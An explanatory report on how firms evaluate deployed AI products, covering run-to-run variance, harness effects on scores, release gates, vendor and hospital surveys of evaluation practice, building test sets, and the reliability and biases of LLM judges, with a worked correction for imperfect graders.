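# Evaluation of Deployed AI Systems: Operational Practice or Marketing

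## What separates evaluation used in operations from evaluation used to sell

Evaluation of deployed AI systems means testing and measuring AI products that people already use, such as chatbots that answer customers or assistants that write code. Many of these products run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. The firm that offers the product often rents the model from a developer such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI and builds the rest itself. It can test the product before each change, watch it in use, pay outsiders to examine it and publish the scores. People outside the firm can't easily tell whether a score helps decide if a new version reaches customers or only describes the product to potential buyers.

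### Why one test is not enough

A language model chooses each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a poor one the next. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but some variation remains even at zero. *GYROval* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the servers process many requests together and do slightly different arithmetic depending on the size of the batch. With software that removed this effect, all 1,000 answers matched.

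The problem is worse for agents, which are programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a database. A small early difference can change the steps that follow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested twelve combinations of model, temperature and surrounding software, running each one ten times on the same 500 software-repair tasks. Nothing changed between runs of the same combination, yet its best and worst scores lay 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. One agent at temperature zero scored 19.8% on its worst run and 25.2% on its best. A supplier who announces a gain of two or three points from one run may therefore be reporting chance variation. Averages also hide unreliability. Another agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on a typical attempt, but only 15.5% of them five times out of five.

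Even a perfectly repeatable product would need retesting, because its parts keep changing. The developer replaces the model. The firm rewrites the prompt (the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation), adds a tool, changes a setting, or loads new documents into the retrieval system, which looks up text for the model to use. Some changes are unannounced. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites three bugs that affected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, including routing errors on up to 16% of requests, although the interface that customers connect to had not changed. The paper's own experiment, which used 25 prompts entered by hand on Claude's website, is weaker evidence. Sonnet 4's database code passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests a silent update, but ordinary variation between runs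 could also explain the result, and a single failure cannot settle which it was.

Firms can also make their own products worse by changing the software around a model. Three such changes made Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, worse in spring 2026, while direct access to the models worked as before, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

### The model and the system around it

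A model on its own takes in text and returns text. A support agent for an online shop also needs a prompt, access to order records, a tool that issues refunds, the shop's returns policy, and limits on how many steps it may take or how much it may refund. The software that supplies the tools, prompts and limits is the harness, which many researchers call the scaffold. System-level evaluation tests the model together with all of this, using the settings that customers get.

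The harness can greatly affect a model's score. The SWE-bench Pro benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems with a rule for scoring the answers. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on it in one harness and 55.4% in another. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in the first harness. These are leaderboard figures that Zhang and colleagues gathered from elsewhere.

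*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of three harnesses and five models on general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst harness, or by 14 if runs that failed because of a software defect count as wrong answers. GPT-5.5's accuracy differed by only 6 points. One harness also had different tools from the others, so the figures do not isolate the effect of how each harness arranges the steps. This matters little to a firm that runs an agent, because its customers get the tools and the steps together.

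The size of the effect also varies by benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates the agreement between different harnesses' rankings of the same models at 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, where higher means closer agreement, though the lower estimate is very uncertain. A firm has no good way to know beforehand which case its own product will resemble, so it has a reason to test the product.

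Zhang and colleagues observe that people read a single agent score as a fact about the model, as a measure of progress in the field, or as a fact about the agent in use. They argue that only the last reading is well defined. Even that reading applies only to the harness the testers used, so a developer's published score is weak evidence of how well a shop's support agent works if it runs on the same model with different tools and instructions.

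*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends system-level testing but concedes that access to tools can obscure what a score means. Product teams face a practical version of this problem. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on language models. They found that 17 struggled to turn results into improvements, partly because a low score did not show whether the prompt, the retrieval or the model was at fault.

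### How firms test a system

Evaluation terms are still loosely defined, but the practices are easier to describe. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invited comments on the definitions of "testing" and "evaluation".

Offline evaluation uses stored tasks, so a firm can run it before a mistake harms anybody. Online evaluation measures quality on real traffic after release, through error rates, complaints, or an A/B test that gives two versions to different users. It captures what people do, but it can detect a problem only after somebody has encountered it. Stored tasks can overstate or understate risk. In a pilot that NIST (2025) published, annotators rated the risk in several applications, both on preset prompts and in conversations with human testers who had a realistic goal. On a scale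 where 10 is worst, a meal planner scored 6.30 on the preset prompts and 3.56 with the testers. An application that had to discuss television series without spoilers scored 2.29 and 3.58.

A grader decides whether an output passes, and it can be a program, a person or another language model (an LLM judge). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that writes "Your flight has been booked". A program can check the database for the reservation. A person or an LLM judge has to assess whether the agent was polite, and the LLM judge's grades need to be checked against human grades.

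A regression test is repeated to check whether a changed system does worse than the previous version. A release gate is a rule, set in advance, that a change must pass stated tests before it ships. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, a guide to its coding tool, gives an example. An engineer shortens the agent's instruction file and removes a line telling it not to log full responses. The edit triggers the tests, in which the agent now writes a customer's name and phone number to a log. One check fails, which blocks the edit until the line is restored.

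Two Google engineers, Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, agree that the main use of such tests is to show that a new prompt, tool or model has not made the agent worse. But they advise against blocking a change on a single noisy run, and prefer to track pass rates over many runs. The spread that Bjarnason and colleagues measured supports their worry. Still, a pass rate that engineers merely track blocks nothing, and where a failure would be costly, several runs before the decision look like the better answer. (Anthropic and Google both sell the models that all this testing consumes.)

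Third-party evaluation is testing by a body that neither built nor runs the system. It removes the most obvious conflict of interest, although the client may still choose the tests and pay for them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which is addressed to outside evaluators, developers and firms that deploy AI, warns that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. The client can also put an outside evaluator's report in a brochure without letting it affect any release.

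### Five signs that an evaluation is operational

The five signs below concern whether an evaluation's result can change what happens to a system. They are this report's own criteria, not a published standard, though practitioners' guides and one law contain parts of them. An evaluation can show all five signs and still measure the wrong thing.

1. The test covers the version that is running. Anthropic's guide to agent testing calls it essential that the agent under test work roughly as it does in production. This is harder than it sounds: after the trouble with Claude Code, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build. An outsider needs a record of what the testers ran. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) proposes a statement of which deployed configurations the evidence supports, and *Interactive Evaluation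 Requires a Design Science* (2026) lists details to document, among them tools, memory, retrieval, prompts and permissions.

2. Somebody repeats the test when something changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) names the triggers: a new model or provider, new prompt templates, a new way of ranking retrieved documents, or a major update to the documents themselves. Since a rented model can change without notice, a calendar helps too. The tests in Anthropic's worked case also run every night.

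3. The firm fixed its threshold beforehand. A threshold that somebody picks after seeing the score can always accommodate the score. Van der Maden and colleagues treat this as a separate decision from the choice of what to measure, because it settles how much failure is acceptable. The EU's AI Act will require it of high-risk systems: the European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the wording, "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, the duty starts on 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator in AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. An early threshold can still be a bad one. Chishti and colleagues admit that they set theirs by intuition, and that a strict one raises false alarms while a lenient one lets serious failures through.

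4. Somebody must act on a failure. One practitioner told van der Maden and colleagues that nobody at the firm would say whether bad scores would take the product off the market; the best answer available was "we'll monitor for trends". Compare the gate in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), which held back a build that cited its sources badly. Over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, no build that passed the gate later triggered a rollback. That result rests on the gate's own criteria, so it is better evidence of discipline than of happier users.

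5. The firm records bad results as well as good ones. The noise between runs makes this matter more than it might seem. The agent that ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% averaged 22.3%, so a firm that ran it ten times and kept only the best run would gain almost three points without improving anything. Anthropic recommends logging every run and turning each failure in production into a permanent test. Of the five signs, this is probably the hardest for an outsider to check, since a missing bad result leaves no trace in a published score.

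### One score in two firms

Suppose two firms each run a support agent that correctly handles 92% of the 500 past requests in its firm's test set.

At the first firm, the version now answering customers scores 92%. A written rule blocks the release of any new version that averages more than two points below the current one over five runs. When an engineer shortens the prompt to save money, the new version averages 88%, or 20 more failures in 500 requests, so the release stops. The head of support has to approve a fix before anything ships, and the firm logs the 88% next to the 92%.

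At the second firm, the 92% figure appears only in a sales deck. The firm ran the test once and has since switched to a newer model, though the slide may well have been accurate when it was made. If a new run scored 88%, no release would stop, and the firm would at most have to decide whether to update the slide.

The first firm's sales staff can put 92% in their deck too. A buyer has more reason to care about that firm's number, because the firm has shown that it will hold back a version that falls short. Real firms often mix purposes this way. The practitioners who spoke to van der Maden and colleagues used the same evaluations to adjust prompts, argue for continued funding and meet legal requirements. The difference between operational and promotional evaluation is therefore one of degree, and an evaluation can become more operational or more promotional over time.

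A buyer could bring the second firm's figure closer to operational use with a contract that sets a minimum score, requires a new test after every change of model, and lets the buyer leave if the agent fails it. Turning an operational evaluation into a sales figure takes less effort. One interviewee described evaluators who reported problems late in development, and colleagues who launched the product anyway and said they would deal with the problems later. If the first firm waived its rule whenever a deadline was close, its 92% would soon mean little more than the second firm's figure.

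## How many organisations evaluate the AI systems they run

There is no reliable figure for the share of organisations that evaluate the AI systems they run. Most survey respondents say their organisation checks its systems in some way. Fewer report tests that could support a decision about whether to release a system, and there is little published data on what happened after a bad result. Most of the samples are small or self-selected, with the main exception being a national survey of American hospitals.

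### Agents in use

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, give the most detailed account of how teams test agents. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams that built 20 agents, 14 in full use and six in pilots. They also received 306 responses to an online survey, and the main results are based on the 86 about an agent in production or in a pilot.

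Fifteen of the 20 teams (75%) had no benchmark set and relied on A/B tests, user comments and monitoring. Of the other five, one wrote its tasks from scratch and had experts supply the answers, and four built theirs from old test cases, logs and support tickets.

The teams' reasons were mostly practical. Two needed months to collect and label data. A supplier of communication agents used different tools and local dialogue for each client, so no single test set would fit them all. An AI insurance agent's mistakes may show up only later, as a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient. Coding agents are easier to test because a program can compile and run the code.

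It would be wrong to conclude that 15 teams did not evaluate, since an A/B test can decide whether a new version stays.

The survey's best-known figures are that 74% of deployed agents rely on human checking and 52% on LLM judges. Only 31 people answered that question, which was in an optional second part of the survey, so the percentages represent 23 and 16 people. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the true share relying on human checking could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 86%.

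Respondents ticked the methods that "give you confidence" in the agent's output, so a team that ran a test but distrusted it could leave the box empty, and a team with no written test could tick "expert review" because a colleague reads the answers. The 52% probably includes more than LLM judges, because the questionnaire grouped them with other model-based methods, such as generating several answers and checking whether they agree.

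"Human checking" also covers two activities. An expert may grade a sample of outputs to find out how good the agent is, or approve each output before anyone acts on it. In one case study, the agent recommends fixes to a live system and engineers carry them out. The engineers can reject a bad fix, but unless someone counts the rejections, the team can't tell from these approvals whether a new prompt has made the recommendations worse.

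Pan and colleagues recruited survey respondents mainly through their own networks and events for people who build agents. They ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence "rather than as fixed prevalence estimates". People who skipped the question or never saw the survey may well test less than those who answered.

### What teams do, and where they get stuck

In early 2025, van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, including designers, marketers and engineers, at firms of every size. The researchers identified ten practices from the interviews.

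| Practice | Practitioners who described it (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with subject experts | 15 |
| Turning broad aims into things to measure | 14 |
| Choosing metrics | 14 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Agreeing with colleagues on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Trying the product informally ("vibe checks") | 12 |
| Turning one-off checks into reusable procedures | 11 |
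| Arguing for time and money to evaluate | 10 |
| Documenting and sharing methods | 6 |

Only three of the 19 actively used LLM judges. None ran a comprehensive public benchmark suite on a product, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

Van der Maden and colleagues found that 17 of the 19 practitioners had trouble turning results into improvements, a problem they call the results-actionability gap. Sometimes the result was too vague. A young Black woman who tried one team's chatbot found it patronising. The team accepted the criticism but didn't know whether to change the prompt's tone, the chatbot's persona, the length of its answers or the whole exchange. A precise score could leave a team just as unsure. A data scientist who builds tools for law enforcement asked, "Which dials do I change?" Another practitioner said it was sometimes easier to redo the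 whole product.

The choice of measure can make this worse. The product managers, designers and engineers on the team with no plan for a bad score discovered in a meeting that they had been discussing different things. They chose "groundedness", meaning whether the customer's documents support an answer, because it was the measure that people rejected least.

A release gate can work despite the gap. To block a new version, a firm only needs to know that it does worse than the old one, and can find the cause afterwards. If only the prompt changed between the two versions, the comparison also narrows the search. Van der Maden and colleagues similarly recommend changing one component at a time and measuring after each change. Their advice draws on what successful teams told them, and they have not tested whether it closes the gap.

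### The case for vibe checks

In a vibe check, someone tries the product, notices what feels wrong and adjusts it, often before any formal measure exists. Large firms also depend on manual work. Van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 332 people at Microsoft, in which manual testing took up 76.6% of teams' effort and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. Earlier researchers mostly saw this as a problem that better metrics would solve.

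Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal judgement is a necessary adaptation to language models. A general-purpose model is not guaranteed to work for a firm's particular use. Its answers vary, and users can reasonably disagree about which are good, so there may be no correct answer to score against. Familiar metrics, such as the overlap between an answer and a reference text, are a poor guide to users' experience in open-ended conversation. Teams also often think new evaluation platforms aren't worth the time they take to learn.

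Some of these checks are less casual than the name suggests. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, asked whether each line sounded like a real person when spoken aloud, and entered marks out of ten in a "gigantic spreadsheet".

An ordinary vibe check best meets the first of the five signs of operational evaluation, because the tester usually tries the product itself, including its prompt, though sometimes it is an early prototype. It can also lead to quick action when the person who dislikes an answer can rewrite the prompt, but nobody has to act. The other signs are mostly missing. A tester who types whatever comes to mind can't repeat the test after the model changes, so a worse impression the second time may come from different questions or from chance. No threshold is set beforehand, and records are probably rare, since only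 six of the 19 practitioners described documenting their methods.

The argument for vibe checks therefore seems right that a person should grade the answers, but none of its reasons requires the questions, the pass mark and the record to be informal too. The designer with the spreadsheet already had comparable prompts, scores and a record. A rule that no new version may ship if its average mark falls by a full point would turn the exercise into a release gate, even though the marks would still be subjective. Van der Maden and colleagues object to the idea that human judgement is a stopgap, but they also want teams to make their informal checks more systematic, so they might well accept such a rule.

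### Surveys with a sponsor

Larger numbers come from companies that sell software for building and testing agents. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports on 1,340 responses to a public survey in late 2025. LangChain sells a tool for observing and evaluating agents, and the report ends by promoting that tool. About half of the respondents worked at firms with fewer than 100 people, and 63% worked in technology. Many of those who described their own agents had built them with LangChain's software.

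Among all respondents, 52.4% reported offline evaluation and 37.3% online evaluation, while 29.5% did not evaluate. Among those with agents already in production, online evaluation was higher, at 44.8%, but 22.8% still did not evaluate, even though the sample was full of software specialists. The offline figure doesn't show how thorough the evaluation was, since a firm that tests every change and one that tried twenty questions before launch could both report it.

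About 89% of respondents to the same survey had observability, meaning records that let them see what an agent did. A firm can keep such records without ever judging whether the agent's steps were right. If LangChain had counted them as evaluation, its headline figure would have been 89% instead of 52%.

Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) applied a much stricter test than LangChain's survey and found that only 95 of 1,837 respondents, about 5%, had agents in live use, compared with LangChain's 57%. Cleanlab, which sells software that makes AI output more reliable, screened out pilots and looked for agents that handled thousands of real interactions. LangChain's respondents appear to have classified themselves, and may not all have meant the same thing by "agent". In a survey of 740 senior leaders at large companies for *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026) by Sinequa,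 which sells AI software to such companies, 51% reported live agents, but only 13% said they could easily tell an agent from an assistant or a simple chatbot. This confusion over what counts as a live agent also affects any figure for the share of organisations with agents that evaluate them.

Most of the 95 teams Cleanlab surveyed checked their agents with methods they had built themselves, and fewer than one in three were satisfied with their tools for observing and restraining agents. Cleanlab concludes that in-house methods leave gaps, but it sells an alternative and so benefits from that conclusion. A more useful result is that 70% of the regulated firms rebuilt their agents' supporting software at least every three months, compared with 41% of the unregulated ones. At that pace, a test score can be out of date within three months.

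The news site VentureBeat does not sell the same product, although it does run a conference, VB Transform, as its article *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* discloses. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 157 people at organisations with at least 100 employees. Half said that their organisation had released an agent or another language-model feature that passed internal evaluation and then failed a customer, and a quarter said this had happened more than once. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*, an article on the same survey, describes the sample as self-selected and the findings as "directional, not precise".

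That half is a share of organisations, so it doesn't give a failure rate for agents or releases. A firm with fifty agents and one embarrassing answer counts the same as a firm whose only agent broke down. The finding suggests that passing an internal test is weak protection, and few respondents seem to think otherwise, since about one in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation.

In the same June survey, 17% of respondents had no dedicated evaluation tools, and only about a quarter ran real-time quality checks on live traffic, according to VentureBeat. LangChain found that nearly 45% of firms with live agents ran online evaluations. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because a weekly review of stored conversations could count as online evaluation but not as a real-time check.

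The results of VentureBeat's repeated survey vary widely. In June, 66% of respondents said that they already let some changes reach production without human review or were working towards it. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports 75% for July and 56% for August on a similar question about changes approved by automated evaluation alone. The August figure covers only respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents. A different mix of respondents seems at least as likely an explanation for these swings as a change in corporate policy within two months.

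The vendors that sponsor these surveys gain if evaluation looks normal, because buyers dislike being behind, and also if it looks inadequate, because they sell products to fix it. LangChain describes testing as "still catching up" and Cleanlab calls reliability the weakest link. Monte Carlo's *Agents in Production* (2026), a survey of 260 practitioners by a seller of monitoring software, reports a gap between the speed of deployment and the maturity of operations. These claims may all be right, but vendors choose the questions and the headlines, so the individual counts deserve more trust than the vendors' interpretation of them.

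### Hospitals

American hospitals are a rare large sample of organisations that run AI but do not sell evaluation tools. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a survey that the American Hospital Association conducts with federal funding. About 2,250 hospitals answered in 2024, a response rate of 51%, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences between hospitals that replied and those that did not.

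The survey is about predictive AI, such as a model that estimates a patient's risk of returning to hospital after discharge. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health records, and the table covers those hospitals.

| What the hospital evaluated | At least some models | All or most models | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
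| Performance after introduction | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Only about 3% to 5% of hospitals remain in each row, so very few said they evaluated none of their models. Far more did not know. The chief information officer typically completes the form, but hospitals most often make a special committee or the heads of departments responsible for evaluation. IT staff had that responsibility at only 41% of hospitals. Some of the "don't know" answers may come from asking the wrong person, but it is still a problem if a hospital's chief information officer can't say whether anyone tests its models for bias.

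The counting rule makes a large difference here too. In 2023, 73% of hospitals that used predictive AI tested at least some models for bias, but only 44% tested all or most of them. A University of Minnesota research brief on 2023 data reports 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias. Those figures are close to the 63% and 44% that Chang and colleagues found for all or most models that year, so the Minnesota researchers probably used the stricter rule. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that tested at least some models barely changed, but the share that tested all or most of them for bias rose from 44% to 57%, which looks like real progress.

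Better-funded hospitals were more likely to evaluate their AI models, according to the Minnesota brief. Its lead author, Paige Nong, points out that many of them can design models for their own patients and test them in-house. Hospitals with less money buy models off the shelf. Those models may not suit local patients, so these hospitals most need to test them locally, but they are less likely to do so.

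These rates are probably a poor guide to how often organisations evaluate language models. A hospital can compare a readmission forecast with what happened to the patient, but there is no check that simple for a chatbot's advice. Hospitals also report on their own practices and have a reputation to protect. Newer figures should follow, since the American Hospital Association (2026) kept its AI questions in this year's questionnaire.

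### Whether a bad result stopped anything

None of the figures above counts releases stopped by a bad evaluation result. A hospital could truthfully report that it monitored a model whether it switched the model off when it got worse or kept using it. LangChain's 52.4% likewise includes any firm that ran its tests, saw a failure and shipped anyway. Pan and colleagues asked which methods gave people confidence, and a test that never fails can give people a lot of confidence.

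VentureBeat's question about automated approval comes closest to measuring whether tests affect what firms release, because it covers firms that let changes ship on test results alone. But such a system could still approve every change, and the 56% includes firms that only plan to work this way.

Interviews reveal more. Two of the practitioners interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues described bad evaluation results that had changed nothing or probably would have changed nothing. Nineteen interviews can show that this happens, but not how often, and people who recommend evaluation to their colleagues may be unusually willing to discuss it.

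A better survey would ask how many changes a firm tested in the past year, how many failed, how many of those shipped anyway and who allowed it. The answers would still need careful interpretation, because a firm that blocked nothing may have excellent engineers or a very low threshold for passing. Records of the threshold and every score would help to distinguish the two. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* reports some of this data for one product over four weeks. Pan and colleagues say they are now working on direct audits of deployed systems, which could compare what firms do with what they report.

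## How a test set for a whole system is built and graded

An online shop that wants to test its support agent has to build its own test set, because no public benchmark will cover its returns policy, order database and customers. The shop has to choose tasks, define a good result for each, and decide who or what will grade the outputs. A mistake at any of these steps can make a release gate block good versions or let bad ones through.

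### Building the tasks

"Handles refunds well" is too vague to grade. A usable definition might be that the agent refunds the right amount when the policy allows it, refuses when it doesn't, leaves other orders alone and explains its decision politely. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends measuring such components separately. The system's purpose also determines which errors matter most. In the guide's example, a hiring tool may aim to miss no strong candidates or to let no weak ones through. A shop can likewise decide whether it is more important to avoid paying refunds wrongly or refusing them wrongly, but a single pass rate combines the two errors.

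Test cases can come from old conversations and support tickets, which show what customers ask, and from known failures, which show where the agent breaks. LangChain's *How we build evals for Deep Agents* lists three sources for tests of the company's own agents: errors staff run into in daily use, tasks adapted from public benchmarks, and cases engineers write by hand. A pass rate on past failures can't be used to estimate how often the agent succeeds, because those tasks were picked for being hard. It helps to keep a separate random sample of ordinary requests for that estimate.

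A firm can also generate test conversations. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe how their company, Lumivate, tests an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A program combines 34 kinds of scenario with a language (English or Mandarin), an anonymous or known customer, and five to nine customer messages. This produces rare combinations that a month of logs might lack, but it covers only scenarios that somebody thought of.

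Each task then needs an expected result, which an expert writes or checks. It may be a model answer, a list of criteria (a rubric), or the state in which the agent should leave the database. Human graders don't always agree on what counts as success. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students judged whether agents had completed tasks on a phone, and pairs of graders agreed 88.4% of the time on average. They settled disagreements by discussion. If two of the shop's experts can't agree whether a reply passes, the shop needs to rewrite the criteria before attributing failures to the agent.

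Every run should start with the same orders in the database, the same tool versions and, for a shop with a refund window, the same date. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend clearing whatever the previous run left behind and keeping the expected answers where the agent can't reach them. They cite a benchmark for graphics-chip programs that left the correct results in the chip's memory, where the program under test could read them. They also suggest writing a program that solves each task, to prove that the task is possible.

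Somebody should keep part of the test set away from the people who adjust the prompts. The International Network's guide proposes two to five tasks for first experiments and, as a rule of thumb, 70% to 80% of the set for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score only. This split may leave a small firm too few tasks for the final score. If the set has 500 tasks, 20% is 100, and on 100 tasks an agent with a true success rate of 80% can easily score anywhere from 72% to 88%.

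### Programs, people and LLM judges

| Grader | Cost and speed | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Almost free and immediate, once an engineer has written the check | Passes wrong results that the check doesn't cover; fails right answers in an unexpected form |
| Person | Expensive; minutes or more for each conversation | Disagrees with other people, above all when the criteria are vague |
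| LLM judge | Usually cents or less, and seconds, for each conversation | Passes bad outputs; misses faults outside what it reads; favours certain styles or its own model family |

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, call expert graders the gold standard but note that they are slow and expensive. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, list April 2026 prices for 21 judge models, from $0.15 to $5 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text). If the record of one agent run is 20,000 tokens long, a judge model can read 500 runs for roughly $1.50 to $50. A person who needs ten minutes per run would take about 83 hours.

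Grading with a program is even cheaper, but the program checks only what its author thought of. The tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software-repair tasks, miss some edge cases, and Zhu and colleagues cite research that found 24% of the top 50 positions on its leaderboard were wrong as a result. A good check also confirms that the system didn't change things it should have left alone, such as other customers' orders.

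The shop can divide the grading as in Anthropic's flight-booking example, with a program checking the refund, an LLM judge grading the explanation, and people checking a sample of the judge's grades.

### How well LLM judges agree with people

Raw agreement can mislead. If 90% of outputs are good, a judge that passes everything will agree with the experts 90% of the time and catch nothing. Researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa:

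kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, which is what the judge that passes everything would get.

In recent tests on agent tasks, judges have mostly agreed well with people. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 95.7% of criteria across 100 runs of phone agents, with a kappa of 0.89. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a judge compared each answer with a reference answer and matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 answers. *iOSWorld* (2026) reports substantial agreement for a judge that read each run as a whole, but a kappa of only 0.51 to 0.61 for a judge that graded step by step, mainly because the step-by-step judge was more lenient. In all three cases, researchers were validating the judge for their own benchmark, so these judges may be better prepared than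 most.

A judge's results on one task don't transfer well to others. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on three public sets. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, where judges pick which of two chat answers people prefer, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where they pick the correct answer. On JudgeBench the judges' kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. A firm that picks its judge from a published ranking could easily end up with one that does poorly on the firm's own task.

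The same paper warns that a judge with "85% agreement" on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48, and attributes the gap to chance agreement. That explanation seems incomplete, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if there were two equally common answers. The 85% excludes comparisons that people called a tie, and the kappa probably includes them, which would account for much of the difference. The advice to report kappa is still sound.

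### What judges get wrong

A judge's leniency matters most for a release gate, because the gate exists to stop bad versions. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback that models had written about 366 incorrect school programs. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

Judge models also favour their own outputs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* with criteria that a program could verify, which left no room for differences of taste. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if it was their own. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. A shop that moves its agent to the same model family as its judge could therefore see scores rise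 even if the agent serves customers no better.

When a judge compares two answers side by side, their order can sway it. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins strayed from one half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly the same verdicts when they repeated the test, so a judge that gives consistent verdicts may still be biased. Their 21 judges showed almost no preference for longer answers, though earlier studies had found a large one. *Judging the Judges* (2026), however, reports that this preference still varies by model family, and that formatting and style can sway judges considerably.

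Pombal and colleagues report that having several judges vote reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. This may be partly because judges share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger, more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers.

A judge cannot detect a fault that doesn't change the text it reads, so a judge meant to catch wrong refunds must be shown the refund itself. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and showed a judge only the customer's request and the final reply. For four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often because the text was the same.

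Lumivate's release gate failed in a different way. In 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged none. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned the shopping cart or the order confirmation step. But its rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate did not use the judge's scores, so even accurate grades could not stop a release. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

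### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If a firm knows how often its judge errs, it can work back from the judge's score to the real one. Let T be the judge's true-pass rate, meaning the share of good outputs that it passes, and F its false-pass rate, the share of bad outputs that it passes. The observed pass rate mixes the two:

observed rate = T × real rate + F × (1 − real rate)

Solving for the real rate gives

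real rate = (observed rate − F) / (T − F)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for LLM judges.

Suppose the shop's judge passes 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, and the agent handles 400 of 500 requests well, or 80%. The judge passes 360 of the 400 good outputs and 20 of the 100 bad ones, for a total of 380 and a measured pass rate of 76%. The formula gives the true rate: (0.76 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.80.

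If a new version handles only 380 requests well, its real success rate falls to 76%. The judge passes 342 good outputs and 24 bad ones, 366 in all, which gives a measured rate of 73.2%. The real drop is 4 points, but the measured drop is only 2.8, because every difference is multiplied by T − F, here 0.7. A rule that blocks any version scoring more than two points below the current one would therefore block this agent only if the real drop exceeded about 2.9 points. With a judge as lenient as those in *Beyond Consensus*, T − F is about 0.2, and the real drop would have to be nearly 10 points.

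Here, the judge understates quality. A formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) implies that the same judge would have overstated the agent's rate if the real rate had been below 67%. A judge that scores a strong product slightly too low may therefore score a weak one too high.

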